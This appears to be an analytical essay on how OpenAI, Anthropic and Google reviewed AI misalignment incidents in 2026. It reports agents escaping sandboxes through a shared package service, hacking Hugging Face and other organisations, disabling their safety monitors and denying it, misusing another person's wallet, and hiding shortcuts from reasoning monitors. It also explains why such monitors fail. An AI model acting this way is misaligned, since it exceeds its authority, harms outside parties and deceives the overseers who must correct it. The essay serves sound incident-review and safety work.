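Later that month, a behavioural concern did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI cancels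 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission when a task didn't call for them, and that it tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

OpenAI had decided in August to slow GPT-6 Astra because it was worried about the model's cyber capabilities, whereas its later concern with GPT-6.1 was how the model tended to behave. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested the Astra decision could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

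### How much credit the 2025 review deserves

The review arguably deserves some credit. In May 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception mostly didn't block launches, and the company promised that deception and other behaviour problems would block them in future. Sixteen months later, deception helped to stop a launch, as outsiders would expect if OpenAI had kept its promise.

They might have seen the same thing without the review, though. OpenAI tightened its safety and security requirements in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the early tests of Astra. It wrote that preparing GPT-6 Astra for release had required stronger protection against unauthorised actions, one of the two problems that later led it to shelve GPT-6.1. The week before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including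 by getting into government websites without authorisation. An executive who had just dealt with those incidents would have had reason to worry about a model that ignored its limits, even without a 2025 postmortem about flattery.

OpenAI was also under outside pressure. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Launching a more deceptive model that week would have been awkward. But the decision also came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for the decision, but argues that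 no private company should make such decisions alone, because it has strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market.

The evidence also differed, since the test results in 2025 looked good and a few people were uneasy, whereas the results in 2026 were bad. Stopping a launch because a model failed its tests is much easier than stopping one because experienced staff dislike a model that passed. The hardest promise in the 2025 review was to stop a launch in that second situation, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 doesn't show whether OpenAI would do so.

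It is also unclear how high a standard GPT-6.1 had to meet. Jain compared it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI's own tests had shown Astra improving at staying within its authorised scope. The two sets of tests may have measured different things, and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. But if each model only has to match the last, a fault missed in one release becomes acceptable in the next.

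OpenAI shelved the model but didn't abandon the underlying work. According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the faults. The Associated Press called the decision a delay. Gangwar called it a cancellation but also thought OpenAI might still launch the model later.

Similar concerns may have stopped an OpenAI product before. The company announced an adult chatbot in October 2025 and planned to release it that December, but later halted it indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*. This case is closer to the 2025 promise than GPT-6.1 is in one respect, because people's objections seem to have mattered more than a failed test. But some of those objections came from investors, and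 a company has reasons to listen to investors that don't apply to its testers.

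## OpenAI's 2026 incidents: tests built from failures, and warnings not passed on

The people who launched the GPT-4o update in 2025 at least knew their testers felt uneasy. In the summer of 2026, some OpenAI staff saw models getting out of their test environments, but the people who later restarted the tests didn't know what that meant. Around the same time, OpenAI handled another set of failures much better. It withdrew a model from its own staff, built tests from the failures, and restored access only after testing new safeguards.

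### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes the case the company handled better. It involved a model that could work on a single problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw failures that none of the company's existing pre-deployment tests had caught.

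In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark task, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites. Earlier models had given up when they hit those restrictions.

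OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries credited it. The leak did little harm, but a lab can't take back what a model has published.

In another case, a security check blocked the model while it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised what it was doing and told the user openly that it was trying to get around the check. Each step could pass a safeguard that examined one action at a time. A short test can easily miss this kind of failure because the model doesn't have time to keep trying.

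OpenAI paused the internal deployment and turned the failures into incident-derived evaluations, which are tests built from failures seen in real use. It hasn't published these tests, but the invented coding agent that deleted a customer's backups can show how one might work. The simplest test would give a new agent the same system and the same instruction to free up disk space, then check that the backups survive. An agent could pass by learning to leave files with "backup" in their names alone. A better set of tests would change the storage tool, give the files uninformative names, or ask the agent to cut costs instead. The lab could also keep some versions out of training to check whether what the agent learned applies beyond the original case.

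At the same time, OpenAI trained this model to remember instructions better in long sessions, where its models had been worse at remembering them. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

### Did the tests make the model safer?

OpenAI says that improving the model's results on these tests "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". If this is right, the tests are useful for predicting how safely a model will behave after deployment.

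OpenAI doesn't report how many tests it built, how the scores changed, or how often the model took unwanted actions before and after. It also had no comparison group, and it changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so any of these could have made the model's use safer. OpenAI could have partly separated their effects by running the original and retrained models behind the same monitor and comparing how often the monitor stepped in.

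Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model may not act the same way each time, because of randomness and because staff couldn't perfectly reconstruct the original conditions.

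Randomness could make the new safeguards look much better than they are, depending on how staff chose the cases. Suppose the old safeguards have a 40% chance of catching any bad action, and staff collect ten that got through. If staff replay those ten with the same safeguards, the safeguards will catch about four, even though nothing has improved. To rule this out, staff would have to replay every case several times with both the old and the new safeguards.

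The "low-severity" misses are also worth re-examining. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. Both may have been minor, but a reviewer who rates them by the damage done is counting near misses as successes, as Dillon and Tinsley think people tend to do.

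In the several weeks since restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed. This is more reassuring if staff used the model a lot, but OpenAI doesn't report how much they used it.

Even a good set of these tests covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has already noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so it pairs testing with limited, monitored use. Six months earlier, OpenAI's post *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) had described one way to find new failures. An AI model reads real conversations and uses people's reactions to work out when another model did something wrong, and why. This method could supply material for new tests, but only after the failure has happened to someone.

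The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the deployment and describing it in detail. But he argued that reducing the number of incidents leaves the real problem in place if a model will still break its restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task. OpenAI did more than patch individual cases, since improving the model's memory for instructions is a broader fix than blocking one route to GitHub. However, without figures on new kinds of task, outsiders cannot tell whether the model became less likely to break restrictions in general or only in the cases staff had seen.

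### Six weeks of warnings

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on the incident and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which together let readers trace who knew what.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They ran in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet, and were supposed to work separately. But they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents in earlier training runs had found ways to use it to leave each other messages and get online.

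| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the improvised message board, and agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff, who advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Responders and their leaders, who didn't see the significance of the message board |
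| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led investigators to the attack | The security team, then the whole company |

The July 5 row is the strangest because, according to OpenAI, the responders on June 27 had also found the message board that the May team saw. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response weren't aware of the board or its importance. So the warning was lost between two groups of incident responders, as well as between them and the May team. OpenAI doesn't explain what the May team did with its observation, or why the on-call staff let the run continue.

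Without that history, the July 5 responders saw the problem as a compromised piece of software. They took it offline, removed the shared login details, blocked the flaw they had found, rebuilt the service and told its manufacturer, which was a sensible response to a software flaw. But the agents got back online minutes into July 8 through previously unknown flaws.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The agents' separate attack on OpenAI's internal systems triggered the alert that finally exposed them. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the break-in from Hugging Face.

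OpenAI's staff had imagined this kind of incident. In a public talk on July 1, later reported by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned that very capable models might try to help in "an overzealous fashion" by seizing control of the machine they were running on. His talk was about making sandboxes harder to break, but the weak point turned out to be a service that the sandboxes were allowed to use. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

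OpenAI had learned a similar lesson from the long-running model, which staff got back several weeks before July 20. By the time the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, OpenAI had probably already seen a persistent model get out of its sandbox and built a monitor to catch that behavior. The tests were riskier than that model's deployment, but they went ahead without the same protection. OpenAI also used other monitors to read the reasoning that models write down as they work, but none of these ran on the tests that led to the attack.

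Participants in a premortem on July 6 might have suggested that the agents would get out and attack someone. Bhardwaj had come close to saying so in public. But the people deciding whether to restart did not know that agents had been getting out for six weeks.

### What a review on July 6 could have changed

Readers of that table already know the outcome, so every row looks like an obvious warning. Hindsight is most misleading for the June 27 alert. Models are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a security tool that detects probing during the test may only be detecting behavior the test requires.

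Such an alert might have meant little alone but much more alongside the observation from May, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that one hacking test in 100 would lead to a real escape if left running, and that an alert for probing goes off in 90% of these dangerous tests but also in 60% of harmless ones. The alert raises the chance that a test is dangerous only from 1% to about 1.5%, so letting it run looks reasonable. Suppose the responders also learn that the agents have recently been on the internet without permission, which is true of 50% of dangerous tests and 2% of harmless ones. If the two signs are otherwise independent, the chance rises to about 27%.

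The May team and the on-call staff each had one of the two signs. Either group could have reached a different conclusion with the same judgment if it had known about the other's sign.

The hindsight defence is weaker by July 6. Responders had established that agents had taken control of an internal service, and stopping the tests for another week would have delayed research without affecting customers. If OpenAI had required someone to collect every earlier sign of the same behaviour before approving a restart, a search for "message board" or "unauthorised internet access" should have turned up the signs from June 27 and, if the team had written anything down, those from late May. Whoever approved the restart would then have known that agents had repeatedly found ways out, and closing one route would have looked like a weaker response.

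The reviewers could have kept the tests paused until the agents no longer needed the package service, or restarted the tests with monitors reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had the information and resources to do either. The reviewers might also have noticed that three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on July 6, before the cybersecurity tests resumed.

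A reasonable reviewer might equally have read the whole file and wrongly decided that the May and June incidents were the same problem and that it had been fixed. Nobody could have named the new flaws. Some of the useful facts also came out only in the later investigation, when OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Taking out these apparently impossible tasks might have removed much of the agents' reason to look elsewhere, but it would be unfair to expect a reviewer on July 6 to have thought of it.

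So a review would have made a longer pause or closer monitoring more likely, but it is hard to claim more than that. OpenAI goes somewhat further on monitoring, saying that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident gives only weak evidence of how well it would detect a new one. An alert also has to lead somebody to act, and the run continued after the June 27 alert reached people within the company.

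OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary, published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which admits a fault. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Axios reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

No independent investigator has yet published an account of how the warnings got lost. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers June 26 to July 13. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Neither period includes late May, and the investigation was about the agents' behaviour,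 so it leaves out most of what a failure review would cover about the staff.

In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the company acknowledged the activity in May and June in a footnote but declined to describe or count it. The office also asks how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. A reviewer deciding whether to restart a test would want the same number, because it would help show whether events like those of May and June were rare or so common that staff may have stopped noticing them.

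### Who may restart a run

In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The escalation triggers it was developing included attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The team saw both in late May, so under the new rules a similar observation should go to people who can act on it.

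The new rule that staff should pause a run unless they can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes would also have changed the response on June 27, assuming the alert counted as severe. The on-call staff had confirmed that the activity was real. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to continue the run, rather than a reason to stop it as before.

The rule about restarts comes closest to a required review, but OpenAI has published only who decides, not what that person must read first. A manager with clear authority to approve a restart on July 7 could have done so in good faith without knowing what had happened in May. OpenAI could fix this by requiring whoever asks for a restart to attach earlier reports of similar behaviour, including reports from other teams and about other models.

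OpenAI also widened its monitoring. It now requires monitors to read models' reasoning during all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. For models in the Astra class, the requirement covers every use with tools. This monitoring relies on models writing down what they are doing, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of Astra, its newest model, found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

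The attack also led to another evaluation, which measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. This time OpenAI gave a figure, reporting that the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

That is good news for customers but less reassuring for the next internal test, because OpenAI deliberately runs its cybersecurity tests without many of those protections. In these tests, the lab has to rely on containment, monitoring and the model's own training.

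### Nineteen cases, most of them found late

OpenAI began publishing its failures as a series after outsiders found one it hadn't disclosed. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI acknowledged it hadn't told the public about the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) dates the first six reports under that framework to mid-September.

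By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) gives their dates. The earliest was from January and the latest from October 6, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. All four of the cases it added that week had happened in June, and it didn't know about three of them until August or September.

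In one of the four, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. In another, on June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to pay for something. OpenAI learned of the payment in September. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, which a monitor could have detected.

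A rule that makes teams read about past failures depends on how quickly the lab finds them. A diligent reviewer on July 6 could have found the message board, because people at OpenAI already knew about it, but no reviewer could have found the payment made ten days earlier, because nobody would know about it for another two months.

It also makes the list misleading as a record of progress. If failures typically take two or three months to come to light, a list published in mid-October will be fairly complete for May and June but badly incomplete for August and September. The cluster in early summer might mean that the changes after Hugging Face worked, or that staff had searched those months hardest and hadn't yet found the newer cases. OpenAI could make this clearer by publishing how much activity it had searched from each month, and how thoroughly.

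The hospital case also matters to anyone who builds tests from incidents, because the AI model grading the task marked some of the answers obtained by breaking in as correct. Giving a model credit for breaking in teaches it that this works. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading. In another published case, from October 6, one of its AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

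### Agents that switched off their monitors

Four days after that count of 19, OpenAI described two failures in which agents disabled the monitoring central to its new approach. Both happened well after it had expanded that monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts on October 3 while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with the monitoring off.

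No one had asked either agent to do this. The first had earlier been told not to send messages while searching Slack, and treated that as a reason to silence the alerts. The second removed the monitor to make its program match the one it was copying. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

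OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. It might be what OpenAI called "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows its instructions too zealously, or a tendency to evade monitoring. The model's denial doesn't fit the benign explanation well, although a model can also misreport its work by mistake.

OpenAI is developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A good test is harder to build when nobody knows why the original failure happened. If the agents were following instructions too literally, the test needs many kinds of ambiguous instructions. If they were avoiding oversight, it needs situations where no instruction could explain the evasion. A test made only of close copies of the October cases couldn't distinguish between these causes, and training a model to pass it might not fix the real one.

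For comparison, OpenAI could give agents the same copying job many times, with a safety monitor in half of the programs and an equally inconvenient but harmless component, such as a page-view counter, in the other half. If agents removed both about equally often, carelessness would be the better explanation. If they removed the monitor much more often, or lied only about the monitor, OpenAI would have reason to worry about something worse. The agents would have to believe the job was real, which is difficult with models that often seem to know when they are being tested.

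## Searches of old records at Anthropic, and a training error published by Google

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for anything similar. By the end of the next day, it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months until this search.

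Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. All three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

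In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name and got into the company's database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

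### Seven months in the files

The July search missed a case. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR to review.

One was from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on September 9, reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then looked for other targets and broke into a machine belonging to an outside organisation, where it read someone's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

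| Model | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Probably April | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Mythos 5 | April or later | July 24 | At most 16 weeks |
| Research model | June, judging by a date in its reasoning | July 24 | 3 to 8 weeks |

Anthropic doesn't give release dates in these posts, but the order of the models is clear enough. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, followed by at least Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, before anyone found the January run. It normally runs these exercises before a release, so it probably also released the later two without knowing what they had done.

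Outside review didn't help, because the reviewers could see only what Anthropic knew. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR had an unredacted copy and other internal material, but Anthropic didn't yet know about the January run.

The delay mattered because the January model had found the same way onto the internet that the research model used about five months later. If Anthropic had found the run in February and closed that route, it would probably have prevented at least the research model's attack. Anthropic might also have fixed the command for giving up. When it later replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target.

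### Why "one run in 23,500" misleads

The July post reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in during 10,000 similar runs would be:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 35%

This figure may be unreliable in a release team's risk assessment. The formula assumes that break-ins are scattered at random, but four of the six came from a single exercise, the one whose fictional company shared a name with a real one.

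An invented example shows how much this clustering matters. A lab runs each of 100 exercises 1,000 times. One exercise has a faulty setup, and a model commits a break-in in one of every 250 runs of it. The lab counts four break-ins in 100,000 runs, and the formula gives a 33% chance of at least one in the next 10,000. But if those 10,000 runs are 1,000 runs each of ten exercises picked at random, there is a 90% chance that the faulty exercise isn't included and no break-ins occur. If it is included, at least one break-in is almost certain, and the average is four. The lab would learn more from checking each exercise for the fault than from refining its estimate of the average break-in rate.

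Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest how much the setup can change the rate. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, though they aren't strictly comparable because AISI's count covers more than break-ins.

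The count also depends on the search. After finding the January run, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The seven bad runs found by then amounted to one in 69 million. This apparent rate was about 2,900 times lower than in July, even though Anthropic had found one more bad run, because the wider search included many records in which a break-in was never likely.

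This wider search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read them and found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that catches 80% of incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. These four may also be easier to spot than most, since Anthropic had already found them once.

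An AI model that reads another model's transcripts can be misled by what that model wrote. When Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that the internet was simulated. With those claims removed, it flagged about half. The wide search did find this run, but a lab that repeats the search should have the AI reader check some transcripts with the reasoning removed.

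### Three explanations in six weeks

Anthropic explained the incidents three times. The middle account was Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Date | Main cause | Anthropic's view of the models |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | A faulty test setup, "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure | They arguably had good reason to think the internet was simulated |
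| August 31 | Poor operational security, plus two alignment problems | They may have read the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and were willing to do harm to finish a task |
| September 9 | A misconfiguration that exposed misaligned behaviour | Their reasoning was biased and their actions reckless, most of all in Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's emphasis changed considerably between July and September, but it didn't replace one cause with another. In July it already criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to upload its package, and in September it still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It did withdraw its July claim about what Claude believed, which it had based only on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

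Anthropic tested that claim in two ways. It gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had encountered during the attack, without the surrounding story. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the attack, only 1% of the model's steps had included a clear statement that the evidence came from real systems.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was settling on its plan, after editing the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead with the attack in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If a sincere mistake had caused the original attack, correcting the mistake should have prevented more of the attacks in the replays. Telling the model bluntly that the machine was on the public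 internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

### What the first account got wrong

Readers of the July account could have drawn several lessons that the September experiments undermined.

Anthropic's July comparison of three models suggested that newer models were learning to break off attacks on real companies. The newest, a research model, had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped unprompted, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped eventually in many of the others, but the July comparison had relied on a run that may have been lucky.

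Opus 4.7 was fairly responsive to whether it had permission, although it had looked like the worst of the three because it was the only one to continue after recognising that its target was real. In replays, a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which Opus 4.7 touched the real site from about 69% to 23%. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. In a new simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7.

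Anthropic had also suggested in July that clearer instructions might be a simple fix. In September it replayed the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns had passed, and the original run had nearly 1,900 actions. The replays began when the attack was already under way, so clear limits from the start might still work better, but a lab shouldn't rely on them alone.

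First postmortems are prone to this sort of mistake because people write them in a hurry, often for good reasons. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the models' written reasoning was the easiest evidence to read. It also suggested a simple explanation, that somebody left a connection open and the model was confused, and simple explanations tend to strengthen hindsight bias.

The July lesson was still useful because it gave other labs a reason to check their own internet settings. But it gave them no reason to test whether a model explains away evidence that it is doing harm. First explanations also tend to persist. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which covers the September account, says early on that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". This is accurate, but it mostly repeats the lesson from July.

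A lab could guard against this by publishing the facts and urgent fixes immediately, marking the explanation as provisional, and setting a date to review it. The lab should also record the evidence for the explanation in the file. Any reader in August could have seen which part to distrust if the entry had read "we think the model was sincerely mistaken, because it wrote that it was." Release teams also need the latest version, since a copy of the July post in an incident database would still contain the withdrawn claim.

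### The choice between two versions of Mythos 5

The September account also examines Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. Training for the first version included a few tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure on them. Training for the second left out these tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

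Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. The decision resembles OpenAI's choice with GPT-4o, since both companies gave more weight to evidence that people preferred the new model than to a weak warning. Leaving the tasks out wasn't obviously careless at the time, because Anthropic had some evidence that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped.

In a January run, a Claude model attacked a real system after it could neither finish its task nor abandon it. The dropped tasks were meant to prepare a model for a situation close to this one. Knowing about the run might not have changed the choice to drop them, but it would have given someone in the discussion a concrete reason to keep them.

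Anthropic has since compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks of this kind. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This supports Anthropic's new view, but the comparison used a wider set of tasks than the one Anthropic had dropped, so the first version of Mythos 5 might not have done as well.

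### Tests and rules made from the incidents

Anthropic added three evaluations based on past incidents to its standard pre-release testing. In one, the only way to solve a capture-the-flag exercise lies outside the permitted scope. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, much less often than Mythos 5. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. However, the models did severe harm only when they had written that something about the situation was fake. They were right in these tests, so nobody knows how well the results apply to real targets.

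OpenAI published enough detail about its Hugging Face incident for Anthropic to recreate part of it in another evaluation. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring did in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect a model with the wrong tendencies.

The August account also set out rules for outside testers, based on the incidents. Before each test, they should confirm that the exercise is sealed and that a model can solve it. They should write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access", which may be false. Anthropic says it follows the same rules in its own tests.

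### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December, so the explanation for the models' behavior still comes mainly from Anthropic.

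Anthropic found the January run while preparing the files for METR, before the investigation began. An outside reader may need records that the lab assumed were irrelevant in its own search. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

The findings' usefulness will depend on what METR can publish. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. The terms differed in two of METR's other reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR had much better access for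 its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk, but similar redactions in an incident report could remove the details another lab needs to check itself for the same fault.

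### Google's misplaced penalty

In October 2026, Google published an account of a training error that other labs can use more directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task properly, such as editing a test so that it passes. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

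After this training, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relies on the written reasoning would miss those unmentioned shortcuts. A release team that tracked only how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while the model was becoming harder to supervise.

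Anthropic had disclosed a similar error on August 31. It had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and traced the fault to several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various defects. But Anthropic gave no figures for how the error had changed what its models wrote. Other labs can use Google's figures to see what to measure and roughly how large the effect can be, although the figures come from one run and could differ elsewhere.

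*[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalties can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when they apply only to its final output. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a task it couldn't solve honestly, so it had to either tamper with the program that checked its answer or read the answer from that program. They then penalised the model for mentioning this in its output.

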